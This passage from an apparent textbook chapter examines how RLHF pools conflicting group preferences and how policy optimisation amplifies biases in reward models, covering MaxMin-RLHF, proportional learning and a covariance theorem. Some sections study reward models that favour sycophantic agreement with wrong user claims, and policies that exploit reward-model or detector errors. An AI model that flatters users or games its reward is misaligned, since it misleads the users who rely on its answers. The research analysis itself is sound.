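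How often annotators compare each pair also affects the result. If they compared the short answer with the detailed one more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the short answer would again score highest. Stanford's *Aggregation*, another chapter of the textbook, warns that real annotation often breaks the assumption of even sampling, for example by including too many long or controversial answers. It also states that DPO raises each answer's probability in proportion to its Borda count, but its derivation shows only that answers with higher Borda counts get larger increases. With β at 1, DPO would raise the detailed answer's probability 1.36 times as much as the short one's, while the ratio of their Borda counts is 1.17.

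Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's count would fall to 40% and the 60%'s favourite would win. Annotators might do this if they knew how their choices affected the model.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and find this information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while it is worth +10 to each of the rest. Mentioning the grants is then worth +1.2 per user on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave them out.

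Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average benefit rank answers in the same order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently and without unusual gaps in the distribution. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A developer who wants to account for the strength of preferences therefore needs other data, such as ratings of how much an answer would help. But a system that gives more weight to stronger preferences can end up catering to extremists or to anyone who exaggerates.

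Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which people judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had reward models score pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness judgments. Training on both produced a rate of 25.1%, but nobody had chosen that compromise between the two goals.

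To detect such conflicts, they trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. An analyst without group labels can treat a drop like this as a warning that groups may disagree, but not as proof, because inconsistent judges can also produce wide ranges. In one version of the method, penalising answers with wide ranges cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%. Its helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary training.

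### What reweighting costs and when it works

The simplest way to change the vote is to reweight the comparisons. To give A and B equal weight, a developer can multiply each of A's 900 losses by 5/9 and each of B's 100 losses by 5, so that each group's weights add up to 500. The usual formula for the effective sample size then gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times (5/9)^2 + 100 \times 5^2} = 360$$

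If all the judgments are independent and equally noisy, the 1,000 weighted judgments measure the overall preference about as precisely as 360 equally weighted ones would. Weighting gives the developer no more information about B's preferences, which are still estimated from 100 judgments. Collecting 100 more judgments from B would raise the effective sample size from 360 to 655, while collecting 100 more from A would raise it only to 364.

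Whether this loss of precision is worthwhile depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose 80% of A and 30% of B prefer a formal style, and the developer wants both groups to have an equal say, so the target is 55%. Pooling by volume gives 75%, which is 20 points too high, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Equal weights remove this bias but raise the standard error to 2.4 points, which is worthwhile. But if 79% of B prefer the formal style, equal weights would raise the standard error from 1.3 to 2.1 points to remove a bias of only 0.4 points.

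Weighting corrects under-sampling when a group has enough respondents and they resemble the members who didn't answer. It magnifies noise when a group's judgments come from very few people. If each person supplied 20 comparisons, with the within-rater correlation of 0.05 used earlier, the effective sample of 360 would shrink to about 185. A weight of 5 also multiplies the influence of one careless or unusual annotator by five.

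Developers can also weight annotators to match the wrong population. Matching them to the census gives the wrong balance if the product's users are mostly young. Matching them to current users also fails if an earlier version drove one group away, because that group then gets too little weight, as if its members had no interest in the product. And if all the annotators from a group have degrees, increasing the group's weight amplifies its graduates' views without adding the views of members who don't have degrees.

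Changing the weights on a single score can change which group the model gets wrong, but it can't make the model fit both groups. In the example with 80% and 30%, equal weights lower the model's estimate from 75% to 55%, so it still predicts that the formal answer wins and is still right about only 30% of B's choices. The prediction changes only when B has more than 60% of the weight, and then accuracy rises to 70% for B and falls to 20% for A. To get both groups right, the model needs another input.

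#### Copying judgments to match a population

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt a weighting method from survey research. Each annotator's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. If a group makes up half the population but only a third of the annotators, its weight is 1.5 and everyone else's is 0.75. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 2 and 1, so the developer duplicates each judgment from the underrepresented group once and trains as usual.

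They tested this on 3,000 tweets, using real annotations to simulate two types of annotator, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. The balanced dataset had six judgments from each type per tweet. An unbalanced dataset had six from one type and three from the other, and PAIR copied those three to restore the balance. The model trained with the copies estimated how many people would find a tweet offensive about as well as the model trained on balanced data. Without the copies, the estimates were worse, and the error grew as the simulated annotators' views moved apart.

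The F1 score, a measure of accuracy on yes-or-no labels, barely differed between the datasets. An auditor who checked only those labels would have missed the imbalance. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, copying didn't help on the full set of tweets, though there were signs that it helped on ambiguous ones.

The test favoured PAIR because the researchers knew exactly which trait separated the annotators and how common it was in the population, whereas real groups are less clearly defined. Copying judgments also adds no new information, so six single judgments and three doubled ones have an effective sample size of 8, not 12. A developer must keep all copies of a judgment on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the model will be tested on examples it was trained on.

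### Other rules for combining groups

Other methods change the rule for combining preferences instead of the weights. Here is how each would treat the short, detailed and rambling answers, ignoring the influence of the reference policy. For worst-group training, we assume that everyone values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0.

| Method | What the users receive |
|---|---|
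| Majority vote on each pair | The short answer |
| Ordinary pooling, with evenly sampled pairs | The detailed answer |
| Worst-group training | The short answer a third of the time, otherwise the detailed one |
| Population-proportional learning | The short answer 60% of the time, otherwise the detailed one |
| Separate rewards and a separate policy for each group | Each group's own favourite |

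All five rest on the same preferences, so the differences come entirely from the rule.

#### Worst-group training

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with a theorem about the harm that pooling can do. With two groups, its logic is simple. The pooled preference is a weighted average, so a group that supplies 10% of the comparisons ends up with a model that is 90% of the way from its own preferences to the other group's. Their general result is a lower bound on how much worse the resulting policy is for group $u$ than a policy trained for that group alone:

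$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; C\,\frac{(1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon}{\beta^2}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the comparisons, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and β is the penalty strength. $C$ is a constant that depends on the features the reward model uses to compute its scores, but not on the groups' sizes. The minimum gap is larger for groups that are small or unusual.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, Bradley-Terry preferences and rewards that are linear in fixed features. It also requires $\epsilon$ to be positive, so group $u$ must differ from some comparison group by more than any other group does. The direction of the bound is more dependable than its exact form, because the proof sketch squares the error in the reward, which would seem to square $\epsilon$ and $1-\eta_u$ too. The theorem compares one shared policy with a separate policy for each group, although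 Chakraborty and colleagues call it an impossibility result. When groups' preferences conflict, any shared policy, including the one their method produces, leaves a gap for at least one group.

The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle. It then trains the policy. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The developer doesn't need demographic labels but does need to know which comparisons came from the same person.

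The experiments simulated users by having GPT-4 follow instructions about what to prefer. A single reward model trained on two groups became much worse for the smaller one as the balance shifted:

| Larger group to smaller group | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage appears by the time the ratio reaches 2:1. This is expected when the groups want opposite things, because the model has to predict one winner per pair and a modest majority can decide which it is.

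The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. On three datasets, the smaller group's win rate was 45–46% when training used a single reward and a 10:1 mix. With MaxMin, it was 56–60%, and the other group's win rate didn't fall. However, MaxMin's reward models were trained on data from equal numbers of users in each group, so a fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on a 1:1 mix, which gave 52–54%. Much of the apparent advantage therefore comes from balanced data. The rest is uncertain because each test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points.

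The algorithm also has to compare rewards between groups, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't put them on a common scale. An arbitrary constant in one group's scores could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. Measuring each group's improvement over the reference policy removes the constant, but the units can still differ between groups. A group that chooses inconsistently will have scores that are closer together, so its improvements will look small and training may keep favouring it.

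#### Population-proportional learning

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that a policy trained only to maximise reward can give everyone the majority's answer every time, even when preferences split 51 to 49. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best.

Comparisons don't reveal that share directly, but they do limit it. If 40% of people prefer detailed to short, at most 40% can have detailed as their favourite. The method takes each answer's worst result against any other answer, $u_i$, as an upper limit on its share of first choices, and sets

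$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

For the short, detailed and rambling answers, the limits are 60%, 40% and 0%, which match the true shares exactly. The match is usually only approximate, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. The method needs no group labels. It also limits the benefit of misreporting. A group that makes up 40% of the population cannot push its favourite above 70%.

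Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some representation and always choose an answer that beats all others by majority vote. They therefore add a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice. To measure proportionality, they divide each answer's probability by its share of first choices and take the lowest result. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means some group's favourite never appears. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, the films chosen by standard RLHF beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but its proportionality score was 0. Those chosen by the proportional rule won 60% of the time, and its score was 0.49.

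With a language model, the gains were smaller. When simulated groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted, proportionality rose from 0.13 under DPO to 0.14. When they differed over style, it rose from 0.38 to 0.50. In both cases, win rate fell by less than one point.

Giving each type of answer in proportion to the share of users who prefer it can satisfy fewer users than always giving the most popular one. When 60% of a chatbot's users prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, giving short answers to a random 60% of requests and detailed answers to the rest means only 52% of users receive their favourite, compared with 60% if everyone gets the short one. The smaller group gains, but the larger group loses more in total. Proportional answering makes most sense when users see several answers and can choose, or when the aim is to show a range of opinions. If the system can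 find out what each user wants, it can do better than choosing at random.

#### Separate rewards for preference groups

Training a separate reward model for each kind of preference avoids averaging different preferences together. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* tests this with 60 simulated raters, 20 of whom want concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. Its method, preference-aware RLHF, sorts the feedback into three clusters and fits a simple reward model to each.

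| Group, as the study labels it | Accuracy with one reward model | Accuracy with separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Minority 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The accuracy figures matter more than the study's headline result, the reduction in the gap. The single model was right 46.9% of the time overall, slightly worse than guessing, while the separate models were right 67.9% of the time. The gap also changed direction, with the group served best by the single model served worst by the separate ones. With roughly 80 test comparisons per group, each group's accuracy has a standard error of five or six points, so the change in the gap could be due to chance. The gains of about 30 points for two of the groups are too large to explain that way.

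The label "majority" is misleading, since each of the three groups had 20 raters. The study therefore shows that pooling conflicting preferences can fail even when no group outnumbers the others, but it doesn't show what happens when one group is outnumbered.

A developer with several reward models can train a separate policy for each group or combine the rewards into one objective. Separate policies require finding out which group a new user belongs to, perhaps from a few early choices. If the developer combines the rewards, they must again decide how much weight to give each one.

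#### Combining scores when groups keep their own data

Federated training makes that second option explicit. Each group keeps its preference data to itself, scores the model's answers and sends only the scores to a central server, which combines them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four ways to do this, treating countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys as the groups. The server used the average score, the lowest, the highest, or an adaptive combination that gives more weight to groups the model has served poorly so far.

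The adaptive weights react strongly to small differences. If two groups' past scores average 0.6 and 0.7, their weights are 73% and 27% respectively. Unlike MaxMin, the method always keeps some weight on every group, so training doesn't shift abruptly from one group to another. In *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), a refined version improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. It also had better overall scores than the lowest-score rule in most tests. The tests covered two survey datasets and three small language models.

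These results concern how closely a model's predictions match survey answers. A separate model predicted each group's answers to produce the scores, so no group members judged the outputs. The fairness index in both studies is easy to misread. Two groups with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would get 0.96 out of 1, and two groups with equally poor scores would get a perfect 1. The groups' actual scores are more informative. Plain averaging here gives each country the same weight regardless of population, so "average" doesn't mean what it would in a pooled dataset.

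### The case for counting every judgment equally

Weighting by volume has advantages. It uses all the data without losing statistical precision, and it needs no group labels. Nobody can gain influence by persuading the developer to split a group in two. It also suits questions with a right answer. If annotators disagree about whether a summary contains a factual error, the minority may be mistaken, in which case giving it extra weight would make the model worse. Heavy users may also have a claim to more influence, since the results affect them more often.

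The democratic argument for majorities, however, supports one vote per person, and volume weighting gives some people many votes. In the peer-review example, the extra votes go to people who have more free time, receive more invitations to review and are more fluent in English. Weighting each person equally answers this objection without defining any groups, although it adds noise from people who judged only a few pairs. Volume weighting is more precise, but this is a weak defence when groups disagree, because more data of the same kind brings the model closer to the wrong target.

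Giving each person one vote ignores how strongly people feel, as the Pell Grant example shows, and can leave the same group losing every time. In politics, someone who loses one vote may be in the majority on the next, but a group that wants a different tone or level of detail from everyone else could lose on every prompt. Asking everyone for their preferences is therefore not enough to solve these problems. Feffer (2023) similarly argues that combining people's views is a difficult problem in itself for systems that learn from stakeholders how to handle ethical dilemmas, such as whose life to put first in a self-driving car accident.

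For matters of taste, a reasonable default is to give each person equal weight, so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population the system serves. A developer can depart from this for a stated reason, such as guaranteeing each group a minimum standard of service, and can leave factual questions to a separate fact-checking process. Before arguing over the weights, it is worth retraining the model with equal weight per comparison, then per person, then per group, and measuring each group's satisfaction each time. If the results differ no more than they do between random seeds, the choice of weights isn't causing the gap in satisfaction between groups.

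## Measuring what policy optimisation does to a biased reward

Whatever weights a developer chooses, training pushes the policy towards the answers that score highest. As the example of stressed annotators showed, training with a weak penalty can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. If the reward model scores a group's preferred answers only slightly lower than the alternatives, the finished system may therefore almost never give them.

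### How 60:40 becomes 98:2

Suppose 60% of people always prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40% always prefer B. A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons scores A higher than B by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. The ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A by $e^{0.405/\beta}$, which equals $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, a β of 1 reproduces the 60:40 split. With a β of 0.1, the odds of A become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A 98% of the time.

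In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state the general rule that an answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer it. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the policy gives A when it starts from an even split.

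| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If people are satisfied only when they get their favourite, the gap in satisfaction between the two groups is 20 percentage points when β is 1 and 97 points when β is 0.1. Lowering β also raises average satisfaction, as giving every chatbot user the short answer did, so the average alone would not show that the gap had widened.

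The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Dividing the reward lead by β therefore allows an analyst to compare systems. The table describes the ideal solution, which real training only approximates, so it is not a forecast.

Researchers disagree about why minority answers disappear. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the Kullback-Leibler penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward and argues that the penalty opposes the collapse. The second account fits this example better, because a larger penalty moves the policy back towards 50:50, and with no penalty the policy would always give A. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty both preserves variety and holds the policy to the reference policy, so a developer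 can't get more of one without more of the other. A better optimiser wouldn't prevent the collapse, because with a weak penalty the policy that best satisfies the objective is itself concentrated on few answers, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out.

### The covariance theorem

Real answers differ in many ways at once, and an analyst usually wants to know what happens to one trait, such as formality or agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues prove an exact formula for this. Let $t(y)$ measure the trait in answer $y$, and let $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be the exponentiated reward. For a given prompt, the ideal policy changes the average level of the trait by

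$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[t] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(t,\, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

Their β is the inverse of the penalty strength used here, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimisation.

The trait becomes more common if, among the answers the starting model would give, those with more of the trait tend to have higher exponentiated rewards. In the 60:40 example, $w$ is 57.7 for A and 1 for B. The covariance between $w$ and "the answer is A" is 14.2, and the average of $w$ is 29.3. Dividing the covariance by the average gives an increase of 0.483 in the probability of A, from 50% to 98.3%.

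When an answer either has the trait or doesn't, the formula becomes

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p_1\, p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p_1 m_1 + p_0 m_0}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the starting shares of answers with and without the trait, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $w$ in each class. When optimisation is weak, the change is roughly $p_1 p_0$ times the difference in average reward, divided by β. For the example with β at 1, this approximation gives 10.1 points, and the true change is 10.

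Shapira and colleagues note that $p_1 p_0$ is close to zero when the starting model almost never shows the trait, so optimisation should increase the trait only slightly. This holds only when optimisation is weak. If the starting model gave A only 1% of the time, a β of 1 would raise that to 1.5%, but a β of 0.1 would raise it to 37%.

Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are formal and score 1. Of the informal answers, 95% score 0 and 5% score 2. Formal answers score much higher on average, and when β is 1 their share rises from 50% to 67%. When β is 0.2, the few informal answers that score 2 dominate, and the share of formal answers falls to 12%. Comparing average rewards therefore predicts the result only when optimisation is weak.

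Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing $N$ answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Shapira and colleagues show that this best-of-$N$ method changes the trait by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(t,\, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. In the A and B example, the method picks B only if all $N$ answers are B, so with four draws the user gets A 94% of the time. Because only the ranking matters, the result would be the same if people had split 51:49 or 99:1.

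### When raters' choices tilt the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt in the reward to comparisons between an answer with the trait and one without. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the answer with the trait, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, this average equals the difference in average reward between the two kinds of answer. Weak optimisation then makes the trait more common only if the average is positive.

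Training can make a trait rarer even if answers with it win most of their comparisons. Suppose 90% of the answers with the trait win 60% of their comparisons against answers without it, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Answers with the trait win 54% of the time overall, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.09, so training would make the trait slightly rarer.

When the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, as it may after a developer pools groups that disagree, the raters' average log-odds can have the opposite sign to the reward model's tilt. In an example constructed by Shapira and colleagues, the raters' average log-odds favour the trait by 0.32, but the fitted reward model scores answers with the trait 0.07 lower. An analyst should therefore measure the tilt on the reward model itself rather than infer it from the labels.

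### What the sycophancy experiments found

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and this share was no lower for the larger reward models.

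The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of this tilt and ran best-of-$N$ with a separate language model. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This is good evidence that the tilt predicts the direction of the change, because they measured the tilt on one model's answers and tested the prediction on another's.

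The 30–40% figure is less certain. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answers, including an instruction to support the user for one kind, and they didn't control for length or warmth. The reward models may have scored answers higher for their encouraging style rather than for agreeing with the user. The researchers also found that a model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than its starting model, but they compared only one pair of models.

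To stop the amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer with the trait. The smallest penalty that works is $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if this is negative. In the 60:40 example it is 0.405, which exactly cancels A's lead. The penalty keeps the trait at the starting model's level, which may already be unfair to a group. It also requires an automatic detector for the trait, and a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their version of the penalty in training.

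### From a shift in a trait to a group gap

The theorem covers any trait an analyst can measure on a bounded scale, not just sycophancy. But a shift in a trait widens the gap between groups only if the groups value it differently. If training raises the share of answers with clear headings from 50% to 98%, and both groups like headings equally, both are better off and the gap stays the same.

The gap itself can serve as the trait. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the satisfaction of two groups with the same answer, on a common scale. Putting $s_1 - s_2$ in place of $t$ gives

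$$\text{change in gap} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_1 - s_2,\; w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

Optimisation widens one group's advantage over another when the reward favours answers that please that group more. Measuring this effect requires ratings from both groups on the same answers, which is more work than running a trait detector. The measurement also assumes that the groups ask similar questions. If they don't, the analyst has to calculate each group's change in satisfaction on its own prompts and compare the two.

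### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Setting β to 1 doesn't rule it out, because the trained policy also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives B 99% of the time, a policy trained with a β of 1 still gives B 98.5% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A.

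They looked for such lopsided starting points in two small language models by sampling two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length explains much of this, since every extra word lowers an answer's probability. The probabilities were also for exact strings of text. Two answers expressing the same opinion can have very different probabilities, so a lopsided pair doesn't show that an opinion has disappeared.

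Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety. The policy maximises the average of $r(y) - \log \pi(y)$, which makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. With two answers, this gives exactly the 60:40 split that people expressed.

Models trained with the new objective over all possible text gave too much probability to nonsense. One model's perplexity, which is low for natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the objective only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference policy. On a measure of distance from the reward model's preferences, this version scored 1.57 instead of 2.23 for one model and 0.68 instead of 1.16 for the other. The distance was measured from the reward model's preferences, not people's, so any misfit in the reward model would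 carry over.

Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty in two, with α controlling variety and β controlling closeness to the reference policy. An answer's probability is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer it. Suppose the reference policy favours A by 70:30 and 60% of people prefer A. Standard training produces A 78% of the time when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0.1 brings this to 62%, close to the share who prefer A. In practice, quality declined at high values of α, and the method worked best between standard training and fully matching people's preferences.

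Matching preferences is not always desirable. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the dataset they used, and much of that is probably random error. If 37% of raters chose the wrong answer to a factual question by mistake, a matching policy would give the wrong answer 37% of the time, while standard training with a β of 0.1 would do so about 0.5% of the time. The result of matching also depends on how many wordings each answer has. If A has three equally good wordings and B has one, and people prefer each wording of A to B by 60:40, a policy that matches over wordings gives some form of A 82% of the time.

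Matching the population's overall split in preferences doesn't guarantee fairness between groups either. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) define a separate criterion, group preference matching, for populations whose preferences no single set of scores can represent, and prove that standard RLHF doesn't meet it.

### Normalising rewards during training

The training algorithm can also change the size of a tilt. GRPO, which compares answers only with others to the same prompt, subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose a batch contains four copies of A, which score 0.405, and four of B, which score 0. After normalisation, A scores +1 and B scores −1. If people had split 51:49, A's raw lead would have been only 0.04, but the normalised scores would be the same, so they don't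 reflect the size of the majority. Other differences between answers make this less extreme in real batches, but an analyst who knows only the raw reward lead and β may still underestimate the push towards A.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, normalise by the reward history of the user's preference group instead. If $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of that history, an answer with reward $R$ scores

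$$\frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p} = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,\hat{A} + \frac{\mu_G - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the ordinary GRPO score and $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ describe the current batch. For example, take a group whose rewards have averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a batch that averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. An answer with a reward of 0.45 scores −1 under GRPO and +1.5 under the new method.

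Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO favours dominant preferences because it doesn't account for some groups usually giving lower rewards. Their formula doesn't fully support this. All the answers in a batch are for the same user preference, and the formula's last term is the same for each of them, so on average it doesn't change which answers training favours. The first term probably matters more, because it restores the difference between a large reward lead and a small one.

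In a test where the model picked a user's next film from four options, the new method was right 65.8% of the time and GRPO 63.8%. These overall figures don't show whether smaller groups gained. The method also requires each user's group to be known or estimated by clustering, and it trains a model that takes the user's profile as input. It can't resolve a conflict between groups that must all receive the same answer.

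### Models before and after preference training

Direct comparisons give mixed results on whether models represent people less evenly after preference training, as they should if optimisation always amplified majority preferences. The largest comparison, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026), asked models to answer 160 questions from the World Values Survey as members of 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries. It measured how closely each model's answers matched those of real respondents, and how much that accuracy varied between countries. It trained each of five models with DPO and GRPO, on preferences labelled either by people or by GPT.

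Preference training did not systematically improve accuracy or equality between countries. Most settings made equality worse or left it about the same, and a few improved it. Human labels usually preserved accuracy better than GPT's, but they were not consistently better for equality. The study tests whether a model can imitate people from a country when told to. A model could do that well and still give everyone answers that suit Americans.

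*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the positions that models take on topics such as abortion. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, largely set these positions. Later preference training with three algorithms on two popular datasets hardly changed them. The covariance theorem predicts this result if the reward barely distinguishes between positions, which could happen if the chosen and rejected answers in those datasets usually took similar positions.

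Ovalle, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, found larger changes. They had models continue sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid" and used an automatic classifier to label whether the text portrayed the person negatively. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the classifier labelled text as negative when it was about transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people than when it was about men and women. All the DPO training used a β of 0.1.

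| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | DPO directly from the base model | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The gap in Llama 13B more than tripled between the first and last columns, but supervised fine-tuning accounts for 8.4 of the 9.2 points. The rest is within the margin of error, so comparing only those two columns would overstate the effect of preference training. In Llama 7B, the two stages contributed about equally. DPO applied directly to the base model narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, made almost no difference in Llama 7B and widened it in Llama 13B. The same algorithm with the same penalty strength can therefore reduce a bias in one model and increase it in another. These figures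 concern people described in the text, so they don't show how well the models serve gender-diverse users.

### The measurement procedure

To find out what optimisation did in a particular system, an analyst must take the same measurements of the starting model, the reward model and the final policy.

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts that played no part in training, including some on which the groups are known to disagree. Define the trait in advance, like the measure of the gap.
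2. Draw many answers to each prompt from the starting model. Record the trait, and have members of each group rate a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
3. Score the same answers with the reward model and calculate the covariance between the score and the trait, as well as between the score and the difference in the groups' satisfaction.
4. Predict the result at several values of β by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and recalculating the averages. This requires no training.
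5. Train a policy at each of those values from the same starting model, with more than one random seed, and repeat the measurements on its answers.

The predictions in the fourth step become unreliable when β is small, because a few high-scoring answers receive nearly all the weight. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, then at a β of 0.1 a sample of 100 answers has an effective size of only about two. This problem can be detected with the effective sample size formula used earlier for reweighted judgments. Best-of-$N$ selection is a check that takes less compute than training, but it depends on the ranking of rewards and not their size.

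With DPO, the analyst calculates the implicit reward from the finished policy, so it can't be used to predict that policy's behaviour. Fitting an ordinary reward model to the same comparisons gives an independent prediction, and the analyst can test how reliable that prediction is by planting a known bias in the comparisons.

A gap that already exists in the starting model comes from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, and changing the preference data may not remove it. If the gap first appears in the policy, grows as β falls and roughly matches the prediction, the reward's bias and the optimisation together explain it. The developer can then correct the reward, use a larger β or train for more varied answers. If the policy shifts much further than predicted, or in the other direction, it may be exploiting errors in the reward model on answers that the starting model rarely gives. To test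 this, the analyst can have group members rate the final policy's highest-scoring answers. If they rate these answers poorly, the reward model needs new comparisons on similar answers.

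## Working out whether feedback widens the gap or lets it settle

The checks so far describe a single round of training. If the system's behaviour also shapes the data for the next round, a small gap may grow into a large one or fade without any repair. Behaviour can shape the data through two feedback loops. In a participation loop, badly served users leave, or stay but stop rating answers, so the next version learns less about what they want. In an output loop, the model's own answers become the next version's training examples, labels or options.

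A pipeline can contain one loop without the other. If salaried annotators choose among the current model's answers, losing users doesn't change the data, but a lack of variety in the answers can carry over from one version to the next. A speech recogniser that learns only from recordings people have transcribed never trains on its own output, but it can still lose speakers whose accents it handles badly. A loop doesn't always make things worse. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) classifies feedback loops and describes a simulated recommender in which some of them reduced bias and another settled at a biased equilibrium.

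### A model of users who leave or stay

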